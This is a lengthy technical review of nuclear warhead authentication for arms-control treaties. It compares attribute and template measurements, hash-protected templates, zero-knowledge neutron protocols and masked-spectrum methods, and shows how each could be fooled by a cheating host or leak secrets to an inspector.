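A host has more reason to present hoaxes once dismantlement earns credit, so inspectors would do better to measure a store early, before the host knows which types will qualify.

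A minority of hoaxes can also spoil the template if the instrument averages every item in the store. Suppose that one item in five is a hoax with 5 per cent more counts than a genuine warhead in a bin of 20,000. Against a correct template with no tolerance for differences between items, those 1,000 extra counts would add 50 to the chi-squared score, and the hoax would nearly always fail. If the instrument instead builds the template from the whole store and sets its tolerance from the spread it finds there, the hoaxes raise the average by 1 per cent, so each is only 4 per cent above it. They also create a spread of 2 per cent around the average, even if the genuine warheads are identical. The same hoax then adds less than 4 to the score.

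The instrument should therefore check whether the measurements form one group or two before it averages them. It has to do this behind the information barrier, and the inspectors have to trust the result without seeing the data.

### Testing the reference item first

Tewell lists attribute measurements as another way to establish a template. The parties would first test the proposed reference item for, say, more than 2 kg of plutonium with a low isotopic ratio, and make a template from it only if it passed. That excludes the empty container. The parties can also test this one item more thoroughly than would be practical for every warhead, perhaps for days.

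This method assumes that an item with the right attributes is a warhead, which is also the weakness of the attribute approach. A host could machine 2.1 kg of old weapon-grade plutonium into a plain cylinder, and the cylinder would pass. A template made from it would reject real pits and accept other cylinders. The parties could hardly use this method for uranium components, because there has been no comparable demonstration of uranium attributes.

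The attribute test still increases the amount of plutonium the fraud requires, because every later item has to match the reference item. If the comparison reliably detects missing plutonium, a host that wants credit for 1,000 hoaxes has to put more than 2 kg into each, or over 2 tonnes in total. It would keep its finished weapons but give up the material for many more. That may be enough for a treaty meant mainly to remove plutonium, but it is less likely to be enough for one meant to remove usable weapons.

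The National Academies suggest going further by monitoring the dismantlement of one randomly selected weapon of each type and making templates of both the complete weapon and its components. This links the weapon's template to the pit's, so an inspector who later sees a matching weapon enter a dismantlement site knows what signature to expect from the pit that comes out. It does not show that the weapon would have worked, because a hoax can also contain convincing components, so the random selection still has to provide most of the assurance.

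### Types that are no longer deployed

Many of the warheads that a future treaty might cover are no longer on any missile. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia pledged to withdraw several kinds of short-range weapon, including nuclear artillery shells and landmines. The National Academies reported in 2005 that the United States had dismantled all its such weapons, while Russia might still be storing air-defence and antisubmarine weapons. Perry and Zhukov cite a US government estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 Russian non-strategic warheads.

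If a type is due for retirement, the parties can make a template while some of its warheads are still on missiles. Kane and colleagues mention measuring weapons as they come out of deployment. The parties can no longer do this once the last warhead of that type has gone into storage, and they cannot use a template of a newer type instead.

The inspectors would then have to rely on weaker evidence. They could measure a large sample in the store, test some of the items for attributes and watch the host dismantle one. They could also ask for records. The National Academies recommend that states exchange historical data on how many weapons of each type they assembled and dismantled each year. A type with long and consistent records would be more credible than one that first appeared in the year the treaty offered credit for it, but the host writes the records and could falsify them.

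Perry and Zhukov propose a "Warhead Passport" that would make such records harder to rewrite. Whenever a warhead moves or changes status, the host publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the new record without revealing it. Each commitment links to the one before, so the host cannot change an old entry without breaking the chain. If the chain began while the warhead was on a missile, it could still provide evidence of that deployment after the warhead was retired.

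The passport cannot verify a warhead's history from before the passport was started, and it preserves false entries as well as true ones. Perry and Zhukov accept that the system depends on accurate underlying data, but they argue that both countries have good reasons to keep their existing inventory databases accurate, since errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons, and that a fake second database would be costly to maintain. This gives some assurance about warheads that the host still manages as weapons. For a type retired decades ago, no method yet proposed gives inspectors evidence as strong as selecting a warhead at random from deployed missiles.

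### Keeping the template or keeping the warhead

Once the parties have a reference item they trust, they can keep its recorded signature (the template), the item itself, or both. A template takes up little space, and recording it requires access to the reference item only once. The host has to stop the inspector from reading the template, and the inspector has to stop the host from replacing it with one that matches a fake item. Kane and colleagues suggest "dual key" storage, which neither party can open without the other.

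Sandia's TRIS, the template instrument that compares 14 numbers, stores its template on a small memory device and adds a digital signature, a code that reveals any later change to the data. Anyone with the signing key could sign an altered template, so *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019) also describes physical custody. The host does all the handling while the inspector watches. After the first measurement, the host seals the memory device in a tamper-indicating enclosure and places the instrument in separate custody. At the next inspection, the parties check the seal, take out the device, measure the items and seal everything again.

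Under Hecla and Danagoulian's scheme, the parties keep the reference item and measure it alongside each candidate. This has a technical advantage, since a change in the detector or the beam affects both measurements. But the parties have to guard a warhead or pit for as long as the dismantlement continues, perhaps for decades. Marleau and colleagues, who reviewed a similar scheme, regard this as a significant extra burden. The one benefit they see in return is that inspectors no longer need custody of the host's recorded template if they can choose the authenticated item for measurement at any time and check the recording against it.

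Prototype equipment for guarding stored weapons already exists. The National Academies describe a system from Los Alamos that covers each container with a blanket holding magnets and a radio tag. A camera watches for changes in the scene, and a magnetic sensor detects movement of the blanket. A computer sends an "all ok" signal until one of the sensors detects a disturbance. A strong outside magnet might interfere with the magnetic sensor, so the system needs protection against that.

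If the parties keep both the item and its template, they can use each to check the other. If a camera fails for an hour, for example, and the inspectors can no longer be sure that the reference item is the one they sealed, they can measure it again and compare the result with the template. A match would not rule out a swap for another warhead of the same type, because templates are poor at distinguishing individual items, but such a swap would not harm the comparison. *Templating as a Chain of Custody Tool for Arms Control* recommends using templates more generally to maintain confidence in items as they move through the treaty process, and sees a potentially large role for them there. It attributes the declining interest in templates for authentication to the difficulty of storing and handling secret data.

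### What a published hash proves

The Princeton team would replace electronic storage with a punched card and use mathematics in place of the inspector's seal. Their method depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short code. The same data always give the same code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the data, or to find two sets of data that share a code. Glaser and colleagues use the standard function SHA3-512, whose code is 512 bits long. The procedure runs as follows:

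1. The host measures a warhead of the type in private and punches the 12 template counts into a card.
2. The instrument reads the card and displays its hash, which the inspector writes down.
3. The instrument measures the trusted reference item and compares it with the card.
4. If the item passes, both parties accept the card and its hash.
5. At every later inspection, the instrument displays the hash again and the inspector checks that it is the same.

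The hash comes before the measurement so that the host cannot adjust the template afterwards. The host can then keep the card in its own safe, since changing even one hole would change the hash. A general search for two cards with the same hash would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

The card has 512 positions. The template counts fill 288 of them, and a checksum that catches reading errors takes 16. The other 208 are padding, which the host chooses and keeps secret. Without padding, the inspector could guess likely templates, calculate the hash of each and look for a match. If she knew enough physics to narrow 11 of the counts to 100 values each, the fixed total would give her the twelfth, and she would have 10²² cards to try. A state with very large computers might be able to try them all. With random padding, each of those cards has about 4 × 10⁶² versions. The host would lose this protection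 if it used a predictable pattern.

A matching hash proves that the card is the one the parties validated, provided the instrument has not been rigged. The inspector never sees the card, so a rigged instrument could read a different card and display the old hash from memory. Glaser and colleagues argue that a simple electromechanical card reader would be easier to check than an electronic memory. The inspector could also test the equipment with cards of her own, whose hashes she has calculated separately. The team would prefer to recognise the card by its unique physical features alone, which would remove the need to trust a calculation.

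The hash also does not prove that the warhead used to make the template was real. If the reference item was a hoax, the hash guarantees that every later inspection will use the hoax's template.

The host could also cheat when it prepares the card. For example, a planned hoax with 5 per cent more counts than a real warhead in a bin of 20,000 would pass against an honest template less than once in 100 measurements. If the host punches a value halfway between the two, the reference item and the hoax each differ from the card by 2.5 per cent, and each passes about three times in four at the Princeton limit of 30. A single validation measurement would probably miss this, but ten measurements of the reference item would produce at least one failure about 94 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for an honest card. TRIS avoids the problem by recording the template directly from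 the trusted item, so the host never chooses the numbers.

A state may also distrust the hash function itself, suspecting a hidden weakness in another country's standard. Perry and Zhukov's passport system combines a function from the American SHA family with one from the Russian GOST family, so the record remains secure as long as either function does. The parties could adapt this idea for a template card.

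### Ageing

A template describes the reference item on the day of the measurement, but the americium gamma rays grow stronger as plutonium-241 decays, with its half-life of about 14 years. The amount of americium-241 present t years after purification is roughly proportional to:

1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

The growth is fast at first and then slows down. Over ten years, the change depends on how old the plutonium was at the start:

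| Age when the parties make the template | Age ten years later | Increase in americium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15 years | 140% |
| 20 years | 30 years | 23% |
| 30 years | 40 years | 12% |

TRIS allows a tolerance of 20 per cent in the energy range dominated by americium. If all the counts there came from americium, an increase of 12 or 23 per cent would add at most about 1.3 to the score, which is small compared with the limit of 56. An increase of 140 per cent would add 49. Since a genuine item scores 14 on average, it would then fail more often than not. Plutonium made for American and Russian weapons dates from before 1997, so the americium content of most of it should change slowly, but remanufacturing a pit may have included repurifying its plutonium.

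Other parts of the signature fade, including the gamma rays from uranium-237, which plutonium-241 occasionally decays into. These gamma rays weaken by 38 per cent in ten years as the plutonium-241 decays, and TRIS leaves their energy range out of the comparison. Neutron signatures are steadier, because plutonium-240 loses only about 0.1 per cent of its atoms in a decade. Hamel warns that if the host places an extra radioactive source beside the item to disguise its spectrum, that source also decays, and genuine items may eventually fail the comparison.

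The parties can widen the tolerance for the affected energies, correct the template or make a new one. Widening the tolerance is simplest, but a hoax could then differ more from the template at those energies and still pass. A correction requires the age of the plutonium and the share of each bin's counts that comes from americium, which a spectrum of 12 broad bins does not provide. If the host punches the corrected values into a new card, the hash changes and the inspector cannot tell an honest correction from a false one. The instrument could instead calculate the correction from the original card and the date, but the inspector would then have to trust its clock and the additional software.

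A new template is more reliable if the parties still have the sealed reference item, because the item has aged with the rest of the stock. They can measure it again and validate a new card as they did the old one. If they kept only the recorded template, they would have to validate the new card with a warhead that had recently matched the old one. A host could then use each renewal to move the template slightly towards a planned hoax, staying within the tolerance every time. The inspectors can prevent this by keeping at least one reference item under seal, or by going back to the missiles for another.

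## What each approach reveals, and comparisons that never record the signature

Seals and hashes stop either party from changing a template unnoticed. The host also has to consider how much the inspector learns when the equipment works properly and every item passes.

After an item passes an attribute test, the inspector knows that it lies on the permitted side of each limit, all of which were public before the measurement. This discloses very little about one item but can disclose more about a whole arsenal. If every American pit passed a test at 2 kg, the inspector would have learned a minimum mass four times the declassified 500 g. A failed test also discloses information, and a display with a separate light for each attribute shows which property fell short. A single light for all of them discloses less, but it gives an honest host less help in explaining a failure.

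Template matching does not reveal the value of any warhead property, but its results sort the items into types. Suppose a host presents 300 containers over several years and the parties need four templates. The inspector then knows that the containers hold four types, how many there are of each, and which container holds which type. This reveals nothing new if the host already declares that information, but a host that regards the make-up of its arsenal as secret may prefer attribute verification.

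| | Attributes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Learned when one item passes | It is on the right side of each published limit | It matches the reference item |
| Learned from many items | A minimum or maximum for the whole stock | The number of types and of items in each |
| Secret data during a measurement | Usually a detailed spectrum and neutron counts | Sometimes only a coarse spectrum |
| Secret data between inspections | None | The template |

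### Limits that move

An inspector who could choose a new limit for every test would soon find the hidden value. Suppose she knows only that a component contains between 0 and 4,096 g of plutonium, and the true mass is 2,500 g. She sets the first limit at 2,048 g and the item passes, so the mass is in the upper half of the range. It fails at 3,072 g and again at 2,560 g, which leaves 2,048 to 2,560 g. Each answer halves the range, so after k tests its width is:

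4,096 g / 2ᵏ

Ten tests narrow the range by a factor of 1,024, to 4 g. If the instrument's random error is 5 per cent, or 125 g here, single answers become unreliable after about five tests, and the inspector has to repeat each later test, which slows the search. The parties can prevent the search by fixing the limits before the first inspection.

A fixed limit can also leak information if the inspector may test the same item many times. With a 2 kg limit and a 5 per cent error, an item that contains 2.1 kg passes 83 per cent of the time. An inspector who saw it pass 83 times in 100 could estimate its mass to within about 16 g. An item well above the limit passes practically every time, so repeated tests disclose nothing more. Setting the limit far from the true values therefore both protects secrets and reduces false rejections. The parties should also agree how often anyone may repeat a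 test.

In a template comparison, an inspector who varied the tolerance would learn how much two warheads differ, but not what either contains. Keeping the contents secret depends on using the host's own reference item. If the inspector could substitute a plutonium ball of known mass, and then a heavier one, each comparison would become an attribute test with a limit she chose. She can safely use known objects to check the equipment only if the instrument never compares them with a warhead.

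### What a failed barrier would expose

If the information barrier leaks during a measurement, both approaches expose the raw data on the item in front of the detector. An attribute instrument often exposes more, because its germanium detector records a sharp spectrum that contains clues to age and shielding. TRIS, Sandia's template instrument, uses a sodium iodide detector, which blurs the spectral lines together before any electronics process the signal, so nobody can steal the finer detail. Glaser and colleagues report that further experiments have shown a way to match templates without revealing classified information.

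An attribute instrument can erase its readings after each item, but a template has to be kept until the next inspection. A thief may have years to steal the template, which describes every warhead of its type.

An instrument can also avoid assembling a spectrum at all. MacGahan (2015), in *Treaty Verification without an Information Barrier*, gives each energy range a weight, positive if counts there suggest the trusted object and negative if they suggest the other candidate. When the detector registers a particle, the instrument adds the weight for its energy to a running total and discards the reading:

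t = w(E₁) + w(E₂) + w(E₃) + …

At the end, the instrument compares t with a limit. In simulations, this test distinguished plutonium surrounded by depleted uranium from plutonium surrounded by highly enriched uranium. The weights come from the spectra of the two objects, so they are probably secret too. MacGahan therefore splits them into two sets of numbers, neither of which is sensitive alone, although anyone who obtained both could reconstruct the weights. The test is also "inherently spoofable" because it only decides between two known objects, so a third object passes if its t falls on the right side of the limit.

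### Two cups of marbles

Researchers at Princeton wanted a measurement that produces no secret data. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify. Their alternative uses an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

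Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with an example in which Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups contain equal numbers of marbles, without revealing the number. If each cup contains 30, she puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets, out of Bob's sight. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. He finds 100 in each, as they had agreed, but doesn't learn how many were in each cup.

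Suppose Alice is cheating and the cups contain 30 and 40. She can prepare buckets of 70 and 60, but she can't control how Bob pairs them with the cups. Half the time he pairs them wrongly and finds 90 and 110. If she prepares new buckets for each round, her chance of passing all five rounds is 1 in 32. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth. Scientific American's *Put Up Your Nukes* quotes him calling the approach "almost embarrassingly simple".

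### The Princeton method

In the real system, neutrons take the place of marbles. The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid heated above its boiling point. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet may boil and leave a bubble that stays in the gel. The bubbles record the count without electronics, and a second exposure adds to the first. Gamma rays do not affect the detectors. About ten minutes under high pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets.

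Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure:

1. The parties agree on a total, N-max, that every detector should reach, and on a statistical test.
2. The host makes the detectors. The inspector chooses some for the inspection and can take the others home to check their calibration.
3. In private, the host makes neutron images of its items from many angles. It then exposes one set of detectors for each item, including the reference item, to the complement of the image. This preload is the number of bubbles each detector needs to bring its total up to N-max.
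4. The inspector names an angle and a neutron energy, then assigns the preloaded sets to the items at random.
5. A neutron beam passes through each item into its detectors, while both parties monitor the beam with their own instruments.
6. The parties count the bubbles. A genuine item should bring every detector to N-max, apart from random variation.
7. The inspector picks some detectors, and the parties reset them and expose them again to confirm that they work.

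The experiment at Princeton used an N-max of about 1,200 bubbles and neutrons of 14 million electronvolts (MeV). At that energy, 2.54 cm of steel stops 44 per cent of the beam and the same thickness of aluminium stops 27 per cent. Ignoring scattered neutrons, the sums are:

| In front of the detector | Preload | Added through the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, as in the reference item | 528 | 672 | 1,200 |
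| Aluminium, as in the reference item | 324 | 876 | 1,200 |
| Hoax: aluminium where the reference item has steel | 528 | 876 | 1,404 |

A genuine item thus produces a uniform image, but the random scatter must not reveal anything about the item either. A count that averages 1,200 normally scatters by its square root, about 35. If the host could place exactly 528 bubbles in a tube, only the other 672 would vary, and the scatter would be 26. From many inspections, the inspector could then calculate how much of the beam the item lets through. The host prevents this by making the preload with neutrons, so that it varies randomly too. The combined count then scatters exactly as it would in a single exposure with no item present, which the inspector could have simulated without inspecting the item.

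### How a cheating host could slip through

The host can make preloads to match its hoaxes, as Alice did with her buckets. Suppose there are n items including the reference item, and a hoax tested with the wrong preload passes with probability β. The host does best if it presents either one hoax or n − 1 of them, with the same number of matching preloads. Philippe and colleagues show that its chance of escaping detection is then at most:

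1/n + β (1 − 1/n)

The first term is the chance that the inspector happens to make the pairing the host wants. With ten items and β = 0.1, the result is 0.19. Three independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.7 per cent. But each round also gives genuine items another chance to fail. If the false-rejection rate is 1 per cent, thirty tests of genuine items produce at least one failure about a quarter of the time.

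### The 2016 experiment

The Princeton team represented a warhead with a pattern of 2-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood. Seven detectors stood in a row behind it. For each pattern, the team made ten exposures of about four minutes each and added the counts. The test score is a chi-squared value, which should average 7 for a matching item.

| Item under the hood | Score | Probability of so high a score by chance |
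|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference item | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The first result fits the claim that a genuine item leaves a uniform image, and three of the four hoaxes were obvious. The fourth, the aluminium replacement, was marginal. It would have passed a test that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine items, and a limit strict enough to catch it would reject more of them. The system needs more bubbles to catch such small changes. Four times as many would raise this hoax's average score to around 50, if the score scales as expected.

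The team tested one orientation and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material. The energy matters because fast neutrons interact with different isotopes in much the same way. Vavrek and colleagues point out that such an image alone cannot distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. Yan and Glaser mention a proposal to add a lower-energy beam, since uranium and plutonium isotopes differ more in how they respond to it.

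### What a failed match gives away

The preload is itself a secret, and a uniform total hides it only if the measurement goes as planned. If the neutron generator stopped halfway through, the detector behind the steel would show 864 bubbles and the one behind the aluminium 762. The inspector knows N-max, so she could work out how much of the beam each material lets through. Marleau and colleagues, a Sandia panel that reviewed the original proposal, warn that a measurement with no exposure would reveal the whole preload.

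A misaligned item leaves too many bubbles on one side of each internal edge and too few on the other. The error may be too small to notice in one inspection but detectable when many are averaged. If one detector's count is consistently ten bubbles too high, the random scatter of 35 bubbles hides the excess in a single inspection. Averaging 100 inspections reduces the scatter to 3.5 bubbles, which makes the excess visible.

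The inspector would also like to confirm that the system can reject a false item by seeing it do so. But a rejection leaves part of the preload visible. Marleau and colleagues suggest showing the counts without saying which detector each came from, because one wrong count is enough for a rejection. They add that even the spread of those counts might be sensitive. The host could check the result first and withhold it if the beam had failed, but it could then also withhold evidence of a hoax.

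The panel doubts that the analogy with cryptography is very close. A computer can repeat a mathematical challenge very quickly, whereas a radiation measurement may take hours, so the panel does not expect many more than tens of measurements per item to be practical. Cryptographers also want a proof that the verifier cannot use to convince anyone else, while treaty parties may need to convince other countries. But the panel considers the inspector's late choice valuable with any type of detector, because it gives her some control over a measurement that the host otherwise runs.

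### Two items and one rotating mask

Sandia later developed CONFIDANTE, a comparison method that uses no preload. *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2017) describes a single neutron detector inside a rotating cylinder, with the reference item on one side and the candidate on the other. The pattern of openings in one half of the cylinder wall is the inverse of the pattern in the other half, so whenever an opening faces part of one item, a solid section faces the corresponding part of the other.

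Let m be the fraction of neutrons that the wall lets through from one part of the reference item at a given moment. It lets through a fraction 1 − m from the same part of the candidate. If these parts send a and b neutrons per second towards the detector, it receives:

m a + (1 − m) b

When a and b are equal, m cancels and the rate stays constant as the cylinder turns. When they differ, the rate rises and falls. The data from a matching pair contain only random variation, so the inspector can operate the detector herself and watch the results live, which she could not do with an instrument whose preload is secret.

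In a test at Lawrence Livermore, two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide gave a constant rate, and two different objects did not. The experimenters knew beforehand which were identical. A slight misalignment could reveal outlines, so the Sandia team proposes to reduce the live data to a single number that nobody can convert back into an image. Vavrek and colleagues note that Sandia's work had not shown that this type of detector could resist a hoax made from an ordinary neutron source of similar shape and strength. The method also relies on the item's own neutrons, and uranium gives off very few.

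### A foil of unknown thickness

A different method, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), records a spectrum after the beam has passed through material whose composition only the host knows. The inspector can compare two of these masked spectra but cannot work out what the item contributed to either.

The first experiment, by Vavrek and colleagues, used nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs gamma rays at exact energies specific to its isotope and re-emits them in other directions. A beam of gamma rays with a broad range of energies passes through the item, whose isotopes remove some of the rays at their own energies. The rest of the beam strikes a foil containing the same isotopes, which re-emit rays at those energies. Germanium detectors, shielded from the item by thick lead, measure only the rays re-emitted by the foil. The more uranium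 the item contains, the weaker the foil's uranium peaks.

In simplified form, the height of a peak is proportional to:

e^(−μD) × F(X)

Here D is the thickness of the isotope in the item, μ is how strongly the isotope absorbs at that energy, and F(X) increases with the thickness X of the foil. The inspector doesn't know D or X, so a low peak could mean a thick item or a thin foil. If she and the host change the item but not the foil, F(X) stays the same and any difference between the peaks comes from the item.

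The MIT team used depleted uranium between layers of plastic as the genuine warhead, and replaced the uranium with lead of almost the same mass per unit area for the hoax. Each measurement took about an hour. The four hoax comparisons and one genuine comparison gave these differences in the uranium peaks, in standard deviations:

| Candidate | Difference from the template |
|---|---|
| Genuine item, measured the next day | 1.7 |
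| All uranium replaced with lead | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| All replaced, with twice the thickness | 10.7 |
| Half replaced, with twice the thickness | 4.6 |

A limit of 3 separates the hoaxes from the genuine item, but a limit of 5 would let the half-lead hoax pass. The genuine item's difference came mainly from changes in the beam between the two days, so a steadier beam would make the lower limit less likely to reject an honest host's item.

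Real warheads are much thicker, and the useful peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those of uranium-238. The team estimates that the hardest warhead model they considered would require over 10,000 times as much measurement, or more than a year with their equipment. They calculate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with a beam 200 times as strong and ten times as many detectors, could measure that model in about five hours per orientation. They had not yet tested the method against a geometric hoax.

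The mask also has a weakness, because each isotope produces several peaks and each peak gives the inspector another equation with the same unknowns. With enough equations, she might solve for D. To prevent this, the host can add plates of warhead material, also of undisclosed thickness, in front of the item. Even a perfect calculation would then yield only the combined thickness of the plates and the item, which is an upper limit on the secret value, and the foil would not need to be secret. The experiment left out these plates to keep the beam strong.

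### The same idea with neutrons

Engel and Danagoulian applied masking to neutron resonances, the narrow energies at which an isotope strongly absorbs or scatters slow neutrons. The host places a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam with the reference item, and the detector records a spectrum. The parties then put the candidate in place of the reference item, leave the filter alone and measure again. For a single isotope, the fraction of neutrons that gets through is:

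T = e^(−σ (a + f))

where σ is how strongly the isotope interacts at that energy, a is the amount in the item and f is the amount in the filter, both per unit area. The inspector can find only the sum a + f. The amount in the item could be anything from zero up to that sum. According to the study's calculations, a plutonium filter of 1.8 kg would leave a range of possible pit masses from zero to well above the amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

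The spectrum combines everything in the beam's path, so two objects of different shape can produce the same spectrum from one direction. The parties therefore repeat the comparison at random angles. The host has to supply a new filter each time. If it reused one, the inspector could divide the spectrum from one angle by the spectrum from another, which would cancel the filter and show her how the thickness of the pit changes with direction. For the same reason, the host must never let her measure a filter alone or with a known object if it also uses that filter with a warhead.

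The MIT researchers had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum in place of plutonium-239 and tungsten in place of plutonium-240. The genuine item was a cylinder with 27 mm of molybdenum and 3 mm of tungsten. Each measurement for the isotopic hoaxes took about five minutes.

| Candidate | Angle | Probability of the difference by chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinders with 50% and 90% tungsten | 0° | Practically zero | Reject |
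| Box with the same layers | 0° | 42% | Accept |
| Box with the same layers | 45° and 90° | Practically zero | Reject |
| Genuine cylinder | 0°, 45° and 90° | 94%, 98% and 58% | Accept |

The box shows why the rotations are necessary. The genuine cylinder passed at every angle. The isotopic hoaxes were easier to detect than a real one might be, because reactor-grade plutonium contains about 40 per cent plutonium-240, not 50 or 90 per cent. Rotation alone would miss a hollow sphere with the same wall thickness but a different radius, so Engel and Danagoulian recommend random sideways shifts as well. They "make no claims" of a zero-knowledge proof, since the inspector still learns upper limits on the contents. In simulations with plutonium, the method detected reactor-grade material and a change of 2 mm or less in pit size.

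### Two counts from 500 parts

The masked spectrum still contains a lot of data, and it is hard to prove that it contains no secret. In their 2026 study, Kowitt and colleagues keep the mask but discard nearly all of the spectrum. Their circuit, built from about 500 ordinary parts, counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, which correspond to ranges of energy. After each neutron pulse, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage shows how much time has passed. While the voltage is between two preset values, the circuit passes the detector's signal to a counter. Otherwise, it shorts the signal to ground.

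The first window, from 54 to 58 microseconds, covers a resonance of uranium-235. The second, from 95 to 105 microseconds, contains no resonance of uranium-235 or uranium-238. The result is the ratio of the count rate in the first window to the rate in the second. More uranium-235 removes more neutrons from the first window and lowers the ratio. Without the second window, a host could replace the uranium-235 with something that absorbs neutrons of all energies without being detected.

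The team measured a foil of highly enriched uranium, 0.7 mm thick, as the reference item and a plate of depleted uranium as the hoax. Strips of uranium enriched to 19.8 per cent served as the mask. The ratios were 0.372 ± 0.008 for enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium. The significance of the difference is:

(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6 standard deviations

Measurements of the enriched foil on two days agreed, and a conventional digital recorder gave similar ratios. But the test compared extremes of enrichment. With the same measurement errors, a hoax with a ratio halfway between those of the two extremes would differ from the reference item by only 3 standard deviations.

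Kowitt and colleagues list further limits. The targets were simple plates, no plutonium was available, and they did not test the circuit against a geometric hoax. More complicated objects might need a different second window. The neutron generator was also unsteady, and count rates varied by more than 15 per cent within one day. The 6-standard-deviation result comes from two days without this problem.

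They also moved a narrow window step by step across a tungsten resonance and reproduced its shape accurately. Inspectors could use this to catch subtler hoaxes, but an inspector free to choose the windows could rebuild the spectrum the circuit is meant to suppress. The treaty therefore has to fix the windows in advance, just as it fixes attribute limits, and the mask adds further protection.

### Choosing equipment at random

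Masks and preloads reduce what equipment can reveal when it works as intended, but a rigged instrument could still transmit extra data or display a false result, so equipment authentication is still necessary.

Engel and Danagoulian propose that the inspector supply n copies of the instrument. The host picks n − 2 of them to take apart, and the parties use the last two interchangeably. If the inspector has rigged two copies, they escape only if the host happens to spare exactly that pair:

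p = 2 / [n (n − 1)]

With n = 10, p is 1 in 45, or about 2 per cent. The inspector would have to supply 46 copies to bring it below 1 in 1,000. A single rigged copy among the ten has a 20 per cent chance of being one of the two that survive. If one copy is enough to leak the secret, the formula understates the host's risk.

The rule also assumes that the host would recognise a rigged copy when taking it apart. This assumption is far more realistic for a circuit of large, common parts than for a modern chip. Kowitt and colleagues endorse the rule, but their circuit is only part of the measuring chain, and they have not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, power supply, cables and generator connection.

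When the host supplies the equipment, the inspector has the opposite worry, so the Princeton procedure lets her choose which detectors to use and which to take home.

### The reference item remains

None of these methods can establish that the reference item is a warhead. Two matching dummies would also pass, giving uniform images if the preloads were made to match them, a constant count rate in CONFIDANTE, and matching spectra behind the same foil. Marleau and colleagues saw no way to avoid needing a reference item that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

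The methods differ in what the parties have to guard afterwards. The Princeton method and CONFIDANTE need the genuine item at every inspection. In the MIT methods, the masked spectrum is not meant to be secret, so the inspector can keep her own copy. Vavrek and colleagues suggest joint custody of the foil between measurements. If the beam were steady enough to repeat a measurement exactly, the parties could then guard the foil instead of a warhead.

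## Which deceptions and errors each approach admits, and how the two are combined

A dishonest host can change a warhead's material, its arrangement or its amount, or corrupt the reference item. An honest host's warheads can also pose a problem because they age and sit in different containers. The table compares how an attribute test and a template made from the item's own gamma rays handle these cases.

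| Case | Attribute test | Gamma-ray template |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isotopes, right shape | Detects it if the isotopic ratio is over the limit | Uncertain with few energy bins |
| Right material, wrong shape | Misses many shapes | Detects some, through surface area and shielding |
| Less material than declared | Detects it only below the mass limit | Can miss material taken from the interior |
| False reference item | Not affected | Passes copies of it and rejects real warheads |
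| Genuine warhead of a different age | Usually passes | May fail |
| Genuine warhead in a different container | Measured mass may be wrong | Needs its own template |

### Changing the material, the shape or the amount

Attribute instruments are good at detecting reactor-grade plutonium, because its isotopic ratio is far above the limit of 0.1. The sodium iodide detectors in TRIS and the Princeton instrument cannot resolve the lines that give this ratio, so they can only detect the difference indirectly, for instance through americium. But the amount of americium also depends on the plutonium's age, so TRIS gives it a wide tolerance.

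A wrong shape is harder to detect with attributes, because only the symmetry test checks shape. A gamma-ray template is somewhat better at detecting it. If the host spreads the same metal into a flatter piece, more of its surface faces the detector and the count rate rises. TRIS would detect that change, but the Princeton test would mostly miss it because it stops at a fixed number of counts. Detecting a wrong shape reliably requires measurements from several positions or angles, as the box in the MIT neutron experiment showed.

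A mass limit detects missing material only if the item's mass falls below the limit. If a component should contain 4 kg and the limit is 2 kg, the host can submit 2.1 kg and keep the rest. A template does not have this gap in principle, because the item has to match a reference item rather than exceed a minimum. But the gamma rays that reach the detector come mostly from the outer few millimetres of the metal. In a solid ball with a radius of 4 cm, about 42 per cent of the plutonium lies more than 1 cm below the surface and contributes very little to the spectrum. Göttsche and Glaser write in *Designing a Template Information Barrier Based on Low-resolution Gamma Spectroscopy* that standard gamma spectrometry can confirm only that the item's surface matches the template.

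Neither approach can establish where a genuine item came from. AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, notes that authentication does not necessarily establish whether a warhead comes from the stockpile that the treaty is reducing. The same problem arises after dismantlement. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) notes that a host could keep the weapon it claims to have dismantled and deliver genuine pits from an old store, which would pass authentication.

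### Three checks and a sheet of polyethylene

In *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier*, Göttsche, Schirm and Glaser (2016) designed a template test to cover these gaps. They were concerned that earlier template instruments might miss some relevant evasion attempts and that their developers had not been fully open about them. Their concept compares an item with the template in three ways, each meant to catch a different kind of hoax.

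The first check compares the shapes of the two spectra, to confirm the isotopic composition. It uses a modified Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In the standard version, the software works out what share of the counts lies at or below each energy E, does the same for the template, and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_item(E) − F_template(E)|

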